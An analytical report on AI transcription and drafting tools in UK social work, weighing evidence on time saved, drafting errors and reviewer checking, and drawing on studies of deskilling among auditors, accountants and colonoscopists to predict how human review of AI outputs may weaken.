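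Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural council in Scotland, uses Magic Notes, an AI transcription tool made by Beam. Stephen Morgan, who runs the council's social work services, explained how it works in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a February 2026 webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre that works to improve children's care. The social worker asks the family's permission to record and puts her phone on the table. The tool transcribes the recording, then drafts a note using the template she selects. She edits the draft and copies it into the council's case system herself. Beam deletes the transcript within 90 days.

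The choice of template affects what the record includes. Morgan said that the template for general meetings keeps remarks about the weather and the football, while the one for formal supervision leaves them out. For case notes, the council gave Beam 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good recording. A template serves some of the same purposes as an ICS exemplar, but the one for case notes started from notes that social workers had written.

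Morgan calls the tool a Dictaphone and a typist. That fairly describes the transcription, but the tool also leaves out talk like the football as irrelevant, which a typist wouldn't do. Football usually is irrelevant, but if a boy mentions that his mother's boyfriend has stopped taking him to matches, that might be the most useful thing he says.

The tool also works only from sound. If a social worker visits a girl with a bruise on her arm, the draft can include the mother's explanation, but not what the bruise looked like or that the girl went quiet when the boyfriend walked in. Before signing, the social worker has to add what she saw, remove anything nobody said, check that each statement is attributed to the right person, and notice what is missing.

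Other tools work from existing case records. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), which the Department for Education commissioned, describes software that uses them to draft referrals, reports and care plans. North Yorkshire built a search tool that answers questions about a child's file with a short summary. In a time audit, the tool cut the average time to find a safety plan from three minutes to ten seconds.

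### How many councils use them?

Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies AI's effects on society, found 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the Christian charity CARE. That is roughly two in five of the 207 or so councils responsible for social care in England, Scotland and Wales. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) put the share at over half of England's councils, but counted any use of large language models to support social workers.

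A council can appear in these counts even if most of its social workers don't use the tool. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff but had about 300 regular users in February 2026, because it required staff to take the training but not to use the tool.

Some social workers use AI without their employer's involvement. Social Work England, the profession's regulator, surveyed 155 social workers for *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* and found that 40 per cent had used AI at their employer's direction. *The use of AI in social work and social care*, which Blackmore (2026) presented for the regulator, reports from the same survey that 24 per cent had used generative AI without such direction. The survey was small and was done in spring 2025, so the figures are rough and probably out of date. But a social worker who uses a chatbot on her own initiative is unlikely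 to have a council template or an agreed way of checking the result.

### Time saved, and where it went

The most informative study is the Ada Lovelace Institute's, published in February 2026. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation, it covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, with 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025. Most were with social workers who had used the tools. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that some social workers had halved the time they spent producing documents, which could save several hours a week. Others saved two or three minutes here and there, and some saved nothing because they spent so long checking.

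Interviews can establish that range but not the average, and they may well have missed people who had tried the tools and given up. Keir Starmer, as prime minister, claimed that AI could "almost halve" social workers' paperwork, but a saving of half was the largest reported in the interviews. His claim is quoted on the project page for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*.

Dumfries and Galloway did a baseline time study before adopting the tool. It found that children and families staff worked nine hours a week more than they were paid for and spent a third of their time on administration. The council then piloted the tool in a different team, which protects adults. Morgan said that staff reports and data showed savings of "up to nine hours a week on average", which could mean an average of nine or a maximum of nine. The council planned to repeat the time study after a year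 of full use. That would be better evidence than the pilot, but without a comparison group it still couldn't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes.

The government's main example in November 2026 was a pilot in adult social care in Swindon. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, the tool cut administrative time by 63 per cent and the time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5. In its announcement, the department did not say how many staff took part or how the hours were measured.

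The fall in the average assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30 also counted as a saving. But that conversation is time with the person who needs help. Note-taking probably took up some of the 90 minutes, since Morgan's staff reported losing 30 to 40 per cent of some complex meetings to it. But removing 40 per cent would still leave 54 minutes. Unless Swindon's social workers used the time saved to see people again, each person may have had less of their attention than before.

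Ministers expect social workers to spend the saved hours on families. Research in Practice doubted it, because social workers were already working about 45 hours a week and would probably just work less overtime. Several of the people Ada interviewed had done that, and some were working roughly nine to five for the first time in years. One used the time to message children and ask how school had gone. Shorter hours are a benefit, and if experienced people stay because of them, families may gain too.

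The time saved can also go to the employer. Morgan said that some other areas had used the saved time to give social workers more cases, which he refused to do. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reports that an AI tool could help replace more than 20 jobs that the county council is cutting. None of these evaluations gives before-and-after figures for hours spent with families, so the central promise of more time with families remains untested.

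### Errors and the two-minute check

Even the most enthusiastic users Ada interviewed had seen the tools make mistakes. One social worker found that a draft described a person's suicidal thoughts when nobody had mentioned any, and removed the passage before it reached the council's system. Other drafts got names wrong, or gave too much space to the weather and the family's pets when the main point was that the parents' arguments were distressing a child. One worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

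Nobody in the study thought that errors had got past their own checks, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. Some of the interviewees were probably missing errors too, since people can't report mistakes they don't notice, though they may just have been unusually careful.

Nobody knows how common these errors are. Councils tended to evaluate the tools for efficiency, partly because they had bought them to cope with a shortage of staff and money. The Ada Lovelace Institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. The models have improved since the 2025 interviews, so some mistakes are probably rarer now. But in September 2026, *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reported a warning that the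 tools were "impacting the integrity of written documents", with significant risks for the family courts.

Social workers described checking the AI's drafts in very different ways. Some went through the draft line by line, while others spent about two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted it into the system. An hour of conversation at 150 words a minute produces a 9,000-word transcript, which takes 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In two minutes, a person can read about 500 words, which might cover the note but not the transcript. A social worker who reads only the note might catch an invented suicide warning, because it would surprise her, but she would be much less likely to notice that something the child said had been left out.

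A full check against the transcript could still be worthwhile for a long document. If the tool really saves two and a half hours on an assessment, 36 minutes of checking leaves most of that saving. But for a short note that would have taken a quarter of an hour to write, the same check takes more time than the tool saves. So councils that want thorough checking may have to accept that the tools aren't worth using for everything.

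Some errors would survive even a careful check. The LSE researchers found that Gemma, a Google model, understated women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it generated and summarised case notes. A social worker reading the summary of one woman's case might find every sentence acceptable, because a slightly mild description isn't obviously wrong. The pattern appears only when somebody compares many summaries, which no individual social worker is in a position to do.

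### Who answers for the draft?

The people who use these services care a lot about whether social workers check AI notes. Jed Meers, a law lecturer at York, told the CELCIS webinar about an experiment in which his team randomly assigned carers in England to read one of three versions of a needs assessment. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, an AI tool made the notes and the social worker checked the summary. The third described the same tool but didn't mention a check.

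On almost every measure, the carers gave much lower ratings to the version without a check. The checked AI version did better than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the person could give enough information for a fair decision, but worse on privacy and on being treated as a person. The carers were reacting to a sentence promising that somebody would check, and they could not know whether the check would take two minutes or an hour.

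Responsibility for the check has mostly fallen on individual social workers. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* summarises the Ada researchers as finding that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools but disagree widely about how reliable they are. The rules also vary. Some councils ban AI transcription in statutory work, and some police forces don't allow it in joint meetings with children.

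BASW, the professional association, was early to publish initial guidance, *Generative AI and Social Work* (2025), and invited members to improve it. Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* reported that BASW had warned of biased or misleading outputs and breaches of privacy, and had asked employers to provide clear guidance and training. Almost a year later, BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute was still calling for research into how much oversight is enough.

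The government's guidance, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, followed in November 2026. It is non-statutory and covers children's and adults' services in England. Isabelle Trowler, the department's chief social worker, said at the launch that organisations must take responsibility for governing AI use and supporting staff who use it. This would be a change for the social workers in Ada's study, many of whom were deciding for themselves what a proper check involved.

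### Is writing part of the thinking?

When a social worker writes out why she thinks a girl is safe at home, she has to decide which facts matter and put them in order. As she does, she may notice that the mother's account of the bruise doesn't fit what the school said. If AI writes the draft, she can agree with every sentence without having made those choices herself. This is the main reason to worry about AI drafting, even if the drafts become very accurate.

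Some people in the field told Research in Practice that they feared a loss of skill and critical thinking, especially among newly qualified staff. It gathered views through 18 interviews, two focus groups and other discussions, but didn't test anyone's thinking. It also cited a BASW survey of 350 social workers, in which 32 per cent said they spent no time on reflective practice in a week and another 42 per cent spent less than an hour. Writing up a case may be one of the few chances many of them get to think it through. But a social worker who saves several hours by using AI could use one of them to discuss the case with a supervisor.

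The counterargument is that much of the writing AI replaces was never very thoughtful. Social workers using the ICS skipped the middle of the form and copied text from one sibling's record to the next. Morgan recalled that his notes were very detailed when he was newly qualified and became shorter as he gained experience and had less time. A fair comparison is therefore between an AI draft and the hurried note a tired social worker would otherwise have written at the end of the day.

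The tools may also improve social workers' thinking during a visit. Social workers told both Morgan and the Ada researchers that they felt more present when they weren't taking notes. These are self-reports, and nobody checked whether they noticed more, but someone who isn't looking at a laptop could plausibly see more of what passes between a parent and a child. A social worker could then come away with better material and spend less time afterwards working out what it means.

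How much thinking could be lost when AI writes a document probably depends on the document. Few people need to type up the minutes of a meeting to understand it, but the purpose of an assessment is to reach a view. Somebody who types 40 words a minute can type 3,000 words in 75 minutes, so unless Swindon's assessments were very long, most of the original four hours went on something other than typing. The published figures don't show what that was. It may have been hunting through notes and entering the same details twice, which social workers can stop doing without any loss. But if it was deciding what the facts meant, part of the 63 per cent saving came from doing less assessment.

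When a person didn't want to be recorded, some social workers dictated their notes to the AI tool in the car after the visit. A social worker who does this loses the exact words of the conversation, but still has to decide what was important and what order to say it in.

AI drafting poses the greatest risk to new social workers. An experienced social worker who starts editing drafts has already written hundreds of assessments, so her skill at composing them just goes unused at first. A recruit who has only edited drafts may not develop that skill. Research in Practice also notes evidence from other kinds of office work that AI speeds up less experienced people the most, which gives those with the least practice the strongest reason to let it do the writing.

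### From writer to reviewer

The social worker has a great advantage as a reviewer because she was at the visit. She can compare the draft with what she remembers, whereas a manager or a judge has only the page. But her memory fades. If she took no notes because the tool was recording, she could give the family her full attention, but she now depends more on the tool's account of what they said.

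Poor records are also harder to recognise when AI writes them. An ICS user who left a section blank knew it, and so did the next person who opened the file. An AI tool can fill a page fluently whether or not it has captured what mattered, and an auditor who counts completed sections would see an improvement either way.

Asked whether social workers would become complacent as the tools grew more accurate, Morgan replied that they can't and shouldn't, and that the systems around them must prevent it. His council insists that staff edit every note, and it expects first-line managers to ensure that records are personal to the child and don't look as though AI produced them. A manager who wasn't at the visit can judge the style, but she can't tell from it whether the child said what the record attributes to him. She could check the transcript, but only until Beam deletes it. A judge or a new social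 worker who doubts the record a year later will have only the edited note and whatever the first social worker remembers.

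## Does skill decline when software does part of the work?

Nobody tested social workers' judgment before and after the ICS, but researchers have tested auditors, pilots and doctors who had worked with software for months or years. They measured how well people did the task unaided, meaning without the software or AI. In several studies, people did worse unaided than colleagues who had relied on software less, or worse than they themselves had done before it arrived, but doctors in a 2026 trial did not. The best-designed experiments were done with people who learned a task with the software already in place, so the evidence that software can stop a skill from forming is stronger than the evidence that it erodes an existing one.

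### Auditors without their software

Auditors check a company's accounts, and part of the job is working out what could go wrong in the client's business, because that is where the accounts are most likely to mislead. The large audit firms have built their methods into support software that guides auditors through set steps. Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018) explain in *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* that firms want efficient audits and consistent paperwork that they can defend to regulators. To get that consistency, they use software that restricts what auditors can do on their own initiative. The ICS restricted social workers in a similar way.

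Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, studied auditors from three major international firms, whose systems gave different amounts of help with decisions. The researchers asked the auditors to list, without using the system, the main business risks common to clients in an industry they knew well. Auditors whose usual system gave little help listed more of the relevant risks. Arnold and colleagues put the average experience of the auditors in the study at about six years, and say that those from firms with restrictive software did "much worse".

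This study is the closest match to the ICS, because the software organised a skilled job and the researchers tested long-term users working without it. But auditors weren't randomly assigned to firms, and the firms may have differed in whom they hired, how they trained staff and which clients they served. The comparison was between three firms, however many auditors took part. Dowling and colleagues called their study exploratory.

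The restrictive systems also did more than the ICS. They gave auditors strong guidance on what to decide, whereas the ICS told social workers what to ask about and left the conclusion to them. Auditors at the firms with less restrictive systems could also choose whether to use them. If the guidance caused the damage, the result is less relevant to the ICS than it first appears. Listing risks is also largely a test of memory. An auditor who has always been able to look up a list has little reason to learn it, but she might still recognise a risk in a client's books.

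A second study partly addresses the concern about hiring. Stuart and Prawitt (2012), as summarised by Arnold and colleagues, compared auditors from two firms, one of which had much more formal procedures and left less to the auditor's judgment. Both groups did equally well on two simple tasks, but auditors from the more formal firm did significantly worse on two complex ones. If that firm had simply hired weaker auditors, they should have done worse on the simple tasks too, unless those tasks were too easy to reveal a difference. The results are what we would expect if the procedures had guided auditors through routine work and given them little practice at complex work.

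Neither study can show whether the auditors had lost knowledge or never had it, because an auditor with six years' experience may have used the firm's software since her first week. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, use "deskilling" for both, and say that researchers have more evidence on novices because it takes so long to watch an expert decline. Much of that evidence is what auditors say about each other. Axelsen (2012), in *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge*, linked longer use of decision software to weaker knowledge, but relied on qualitative evidence rather than a test. In later interviews, senior auditors told him that the people rising through the ranks knew less than their predecessors had, though senior people in most professions have probably always said this.

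Sutton and colleagues cite two studies that conflict on whether novices recognize the limits of their knowledge. In one, novices overestimated what they knew because they could do so much with the system's help, while in the other they readily admitted that they didn't really understand what they were doing. A firm that asked its junior staff whether they needed more training could therefore be told yes or no.

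Arnold and colleagues also tested in an experiment whether better software could teach people as they worked. Over three days, 67 novice accounting professionals used a decision system to work through six reconstructed client cases. Some had screens that grouped information the way experts do, and others had a generic layout. Some got explanations automatically, while others had to ask for them. Both the expert layout and the automatic explanations brought novices' understanding of how the ideas fitted together closer to experts'.

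So the design of the software can affect how much people learn from using it. But everyone in the experiment had the software, so we can't tell whether the best version taught people as much as doing the work without it. The researchers also measured how people organised their knowledge after three days, not how well they would perform after six years.

### The accountants who went back to Excel

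The audit software left most of the work to the auditor. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied what happened when an employer took away software that had done nearly all of a task.

The employer was an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 staff, which the researchers call AccComp. Some of its accountants managed records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. These assets lose value each year, and accounting and tax rules in the firm's country treat that loss differently. Somebody has to track the difference, because it can build up over several years into an error that is very hard to trace.

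In 2008 AccComp bought a program to do this. Accountants entered what each asset had cost and chose a method, and the program calculated the figures and filled in a report laid out like the tax form. It worked very well. Its makers updated it when the law changed, and users could view an explanation of its calculations. AccComp also appointed one accountant to attend outside training and then teach the others.

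The accountants gradually stopped paying attention. They rarely opened the explanations, and one remembered tuning out during the internal training because the program handled all of it. They sent reports to the tax office without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office had a question, one accountant copied and pasted the answer the program suggested.

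In 2015 managers replaced the program, along with the firm's main accounting system, because they wanted everyone on one platform. The new platform had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do much of the work in Excel again. The colleague who had kept up with the rules left soon after. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about figures that didn't match. Nobody had been recording the gap between the accounting and tax figures, which the old program had recorded automatically. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the program's maker to fix the problem, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures again.

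Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a vicious circle. A burdensome task gives people a reason to rely on software. When the software works, they become complacent and pay less attention to how the task is done, whether the rules have changed and whether the results are right. As their skill fades, doing the task themselves would be even more burdensome, so they rely on the software more. Managers are in a similar circle, because they see no reason to insist on training as long as the reports are good.

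The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the central problem forty years earlier in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an operator's skills and awareness fade as the automated system becomes more capable, so she is least prepared to step in when it matters most. A less reliable program would have served AccComp's clients worse, but its accountants would have kept more of their skill because they would have had to keep correcting it.

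The researchers didn't test anybody's skill. They held 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at AccComp, between 2016 and 2020. Only four of those people had experienced the decline themselves. The program was already gone by the first interviews, so the accountants were describing from memory how they used to work. Some of the errors may also have come from a bad handover. One accountant said the team hadn't known that the old program made the entries that were later missing, and even a skilled accountant might have assumed that the new system would make them too.

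One of the four people was a veteran with long experience of fixed assets, and she described feeling unsure how to do a task she had once done by hand. Two others had joined the department around the time the program arrived and had never known the subject as deeply. She seems to have lost skill, while they never fully acquired it. Sutton and colleagues, citing earlier reports of the same case, treat it as evidence that experts' knowledge had declined until they were little better than advanced novices, but interviews can't support a claim that precise.

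AccComp recovered after its accountants studied the law and worked backwards from the old program's spreadsheets, and its managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, but they had needed many months and outside help to regain a skill AccComp had assumed they still had.

### Finding growths without the AI

The best measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, and patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Hospitals have begun using AI that analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

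Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how often doctors at four centres in Poland detected adenomas without the AI, before and after it was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives their figures. In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, or 22.4 per cent. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. If the two groups of patients were similar, the doctors were now missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

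The groups being compared may not have been similar. The researchers observed ordinary practice and didn't assign patients at random, so the mix of patients, the season or something else about the clinics could have changed. For example, if the patients most likely to have adenomas tended to get the AI, the rest would have had fewer adenomas to find.

Even if the fall was real, it may not have been a loss of skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the doctors may have changed how much effort they made. After a career of finding adenomas, a doctor is unlikely to forget how to recognise one in three months, but she could easily get used to waiting for a box to appear. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues provides some evidence for this, since people's eyes moved around the screen less when they had the AI. A doctor with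 this habit still knows what an adenoma looks like and might recover her old detection rate within days if somebody reminded her to search, but until then her patients are no better off than if she had lost the skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through three periods: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in total. Six had done more than 1,000 before the study began, and seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted how often each doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, which Norway's national register uses as a stand-in for the adenoma detection rate.

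| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with the AI's help. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The less experienced group's apparent gain, from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates each did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, which raised the group's average. So using the AI seems neither to have harmed these doctors' skill nor to have improved it much.

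This is reassuring, but the trial could have missed a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12. With a starting detection rate of 28.3 per cent, that means a later rate of roughly 23 to 31 per cent, so the data are compatible with a fall of 5 points. The less experienced doctors had older patients in the last period, and doctors find growths more often in older people, but the comparison didn't adjust for this. These doctors were also still learning throughout, and the last period came on average almost two years after each one's first colonoscopy in the study. Either could have hidden some harm from the AI.

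Three of the experienced doctors found growths less often at the end, and three found them more often. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1 to 28.5 per cent, and another's rose from 14.3 to 27.7 per cent. Chance produces large swings in samples of this size, so these results don't show that AI harms some doctors and helps others. If a doctor's true rate stays at 30 per cent, the rates in two batches of 100 colonoscopies will differ by more than 6 points about a third of the time.

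The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI had been withdrawn entirely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once people stop using the tool. If so, it was probably a change in attention rather than a loss of skill.

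Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on the AI, and so had no reason to get worse without it. The AI made no measurable difference to them even while it was switched on. Some doctors found its sound signal annoying, and Pedersen and colleagues think the experienced ones may have been reluctant to use it effectively. The trial may therefore be weak evidence about experienced doctors who do rely on AI, who are the ones at risk.

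Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection of adenomas without AI held steady after they started using AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. This is evidence against a general decline in skill, although doctors learn from many things besides the software over three years.

Gan and Gan cite simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that airline pilots who relied on automation had kept their ability to handle the controls better than the thinking skills that flying by hand requires. A review by Arthur and colleagues (1998) found more broadly that unused mental skills decay faster than physical ones. In another study, of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they made a precision approach by hand.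 Social workers' judgment is almost entirely a mental skill, so these results give some reason to think that it would fade without practice. They don't show how fast, and social workers using the ICS never stopped practising altogether, because they still visited families and reached conclusions.

### Learning with the answer at hand

Researchers can test whether software stops a skill from forming by randomly assigning learners to work with or without it and comparing what each group learns. Random assignment makes this a much stronger design than a comparison between audit firms.

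Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied software developers who were learning to use a new programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the study's conclusion that using AI "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities". Using AI also didn't make the developers significantly faster on average. Checking a program written by AI requires reading code and finding the faults in it, so the developers who had used AI were learning less of what they would need to supervise it.

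Gan and Gan note that the harm varied with how people interacted with the AI. They also caution that the results are evidence about forming a skill, not about how an established one decays over the years. Learning one library is a small task, and a developer who understood it poorly at first might catch up after a month of using it, or she might keep asking the AI and never need to catch up.

Bodkin and colleagues also cite a study of writing, which is closer to what social workers do. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who relied on a language model to write essays remembered less of them and were less mentally engaged. This finding supports the worry that a social worker who edits an AI's draft of an assessment will know the case less well than if she had written it. The study doesn't show that she would be worse at writing the next assessment herself.

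An older experiment by McCall and colleagues (2008) shows the trade-off most clearly. One group of novice accountants learned with a computer system that gave them easy access to the information they needed, while another group had to search for it in printed materials. Sutton and colleagues report that the computer group did better on projects during the course. But when the researchers took away both groups' materials several weeks in and tested them, the computer group remembered significantly less and performed worse. Project quality was therefore a misleading measure of which method taught more.

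The contrary evidence also comes from colonoscopy. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the past records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later independent work than those who had trained without it. With only six doctors, one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference, and the Norwegian trial found no such lasting benefit among its less experienced doctors.

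Still, there is a plausible reason why AI might help a trainee in one job and hold her back in another. When AI draws a box around an adenoma, the trainee can look at it, decide whether she agrees, and remember what she nearly missed. She gets feedback on hundreds of patients, which social workers rarely get on any of their cases. When AI writes a program for a trainee, she doesn't attempt it herself and may never find out which parts she couldn't have done. A tool that drafts a social worker's assessment is more like the programming tool, while one that checked her finished assessment and flagged a bruise she hadn't mentioned would be more like the adenoma detector.

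### When people do better with the software

The strongest argument against worrying about this is that people and AI often do better together than people alone. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a randomised Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent when two radiologists read the scans without it, and they did so without raising more false alarms.

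Some colonoscopy trials have found large gains too. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial of 795 patients, doctors found adenomas in 59.1 per cent of patients examined with AI and 46.6 per cent of those examined without it. The improvement was significant among experts but not among less experienced doctors. The Norwegian trial found the reverse with the same brand of software, so it isn't safe to assume which doctors will benefit.

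These trials measured joint performance, or how well the person and the AI do the task together. That is the right measure for a patient whose doctor will use the AI, but it can improve while the person gets worse. Suppose the software finds 80 cancers out of 100 and the radiologist finds half of the 20 it misses, so together they find 90. A few years later, a better version of the software finds 92. The radiologist, now out of practice, finds only a quarter of the remaining 8, but together they find 94.

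To find out whether radiologists' skill has declined, somebody has to test them without the software, as Pedersen and colleagues did with their doctors. A comparison between patients examined with AI and patients examined without it shows only how much better people do with AI at that moment. Even though half the patients were examined by a person working alone, the comparison doesn't show whether people do as well without AI as they did before it arrived.

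Such a comparison can even make the AI look better than it is. In many trials the same doctors examine both groups of patients. If using AI on some patients makes a doctor less attentive with the others, as may have happened in Poland, the unaided group's results will be worse than they would have been in a hospital with no AI. For example, if the Polish doctors had found adenomas in 30 per cent of the patients they examined with AI, the AI would have seemed to add 7.6 percentage points to their unaided rate at the time, which was 22.4 per cent. But their rate before the AI arrived was 28.4 per cent, so the gain over that would have been only 1.6 points.

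None of this means that an employer should always protect unaided skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that some skills become obsolete, and give the example of changing gear by hand in a car. If the software is always there and nearly always right, training people to manage without it may be a waste of their time. Gan and Gan show with a mathematical model how a sensible employer could reach that conclusion. They write *K* for the staff's skill, *G* for how informative the software is, and *m* for the probability of missing an error while the software is working. Under the conditions they mostly consider,

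∂²*m* / ∂*K* ∂*G* > 0

As the software improves, extra skill prevents fewer errors, so an employer who pays for practice will pay for less of it, even if nobody is careless or complacent.

In the model's worked example, an organisation with the least informative software catches 86.8 per cent of errors while the software is working and 75.0 per cent when it first fails. An organisation with the most informative software catches 99.3 per cent while the software is working, but it stops paying for routine practice and so catches only 21.5 per cent when the software first fails. These figures are invented, but they can be used to work out when the loss of skill is worth it. If detection stayed at those levels throughout each failure, the better software would catch more errors overall as long as it was out of action less than about 19 per cent of the time. The model's actual break-even point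 is higher, because staff start to relearn as soon as the software fails.

On average, then, letting the skill decline could easily be the better choice. This argument is weaker if the errors people miss during a software failure are the most serious ones, or if nobody notices the failure. AccComp's program hardly ever made a mistake in seven years, but the firm still had to explain to its clients why their accounts were wrong.

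## Do the findings carry over to people who review AI outputs?

Under the ICS, team managers had to read and authorise initial assessments. A manager who hadn't made the visit had to judge the assessment from what was written, using the same screens and working to the same deadline as the social worker. People who approve an AI system's work are in much the same position, so the managers are a closer match for them than the social workers are, although most of the ICS evidence comes from social workers.

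### What the managers checked

The most careful checking that Wastell and colleagues describe came from a team manager who always went back to the concerns in the referral before reading the assessment. That manager had an account of the case that the social worker hadn't written, and so knew what to look for and could notice if the assessment left something out. A manager who reads only the assessment can tell whether it is coherent, but an account of one bruise can be clear and coherent while leaving out two earlier ones.

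This is the manager's own account, and people probably describe their checking at its best. Still, it shows that some managers knew what a good check involved.

Other managers checked something narrower. The manager who suggested answering "yes" because a teacher had seen the child was checking the form, and she was right about its wording. The one who wanted to finish without the health visitor was checking the deadline. Neither story suggests that the manager was incompetent. If someone had asked them informally how worried they were about the child, either might have given a very good answer. They probably had the skill, but their job, as they understood it, didn't require them to use it.

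In both stories, the social worker whose name was on the assessment objected, and in the second she refused to sign it. Her ability to overrule a careless reviewer was a safeguard that nobody had designed. An AI tool can flag missing information if it is built to, but unlike a social worker, it doesn't risk losing a professional registration.

Nobody knows how common each sort of checking was. The York team's data included a manager's sign-off for under 2 per cent of referrals, but managers may have looked at others too, because people often left fields blank whether or not they had done the work. The same data included almost no home visits in one authority, which nobody believes is accurate. A complete set of signatures wouldn't have been much more informative, because careless managers would have signed as well as careful ones.

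### Six predictions

Six features of the ICS have plausible counterparts in AI review, and each leads to a testable prediction. Most of the tests would use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real outputs to measure how often reviewers catch them.

| In the ICS | In AI review | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | A queue of outputs, with people waiting for approval | Reviewers miss more errors when they have less time for each output | Reviewers catch as many seeded errors in half the time |
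| Fixed fields | A checklist, a template or the AI's own summary | Reviewers check what the form covers and miss what it leaves out | Reviewers notice omissions equally often with and without the form |
| Measured throughput | Counts of approvals or finished tasks | Reviewers who know that managers count approvals let more errors through | Counting approvals makes no difference to the errors that reviewers catch |
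| Less direct contact with families | Reviewers see the output but not the material behind it | Reviewers without the original material miss more errors | Access to the original material makes no difference |
| Turnover | People who learned the work without AI leave, and people who learned it with AI replace them | The newcomers catch fewer errors than their predecessors did at the same stage | Both groups catch the same share |
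| "We followed procedures" | "A person approved it" | After a failure, organisations add more approvals | Organisations usually find out why the reviewer missed the error and change the conditions of the work |

None of the six predictions depends on experienced reviewers getting worse. Only the one about turnover involves less able reviewers, and they are people who never acquired the skill. If the ICS is a good guide, the most common problem will be able reviewers approving outputs that they would have questioned with more time or better information. An organisation that tested only its reviewers' ability could easily miss this, because someone might do extremely well on a test without time pressure and then spend two minutes on each output at work.

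The evidence behind the predictions also varies in quality. The ethnographers watched people work around the fixed fields at all five sites. For throughput, they report that senior managers at one site were planning weekly graphs of how well staff met their targets, with tables exposing individual failures. They didn't measure whether the graphs changed anyone's decisions. The link from procedures to turnover comes from a diagram that Munro presented as a hypothesis.

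### Where the comparison breaks down

The ICS gave social workers questions to answer, whereas someone reviewing AI output usually starts with an answer. This could make the reviewer's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that AI agents wear down the people who oversee them, cite research on anchoring which found that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. But an answer can also help. An empty box in the ICS didn't remind a social worker of what she had forgotten, whereas AI can prompt a radiologist to look again at something she might have missed. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI.

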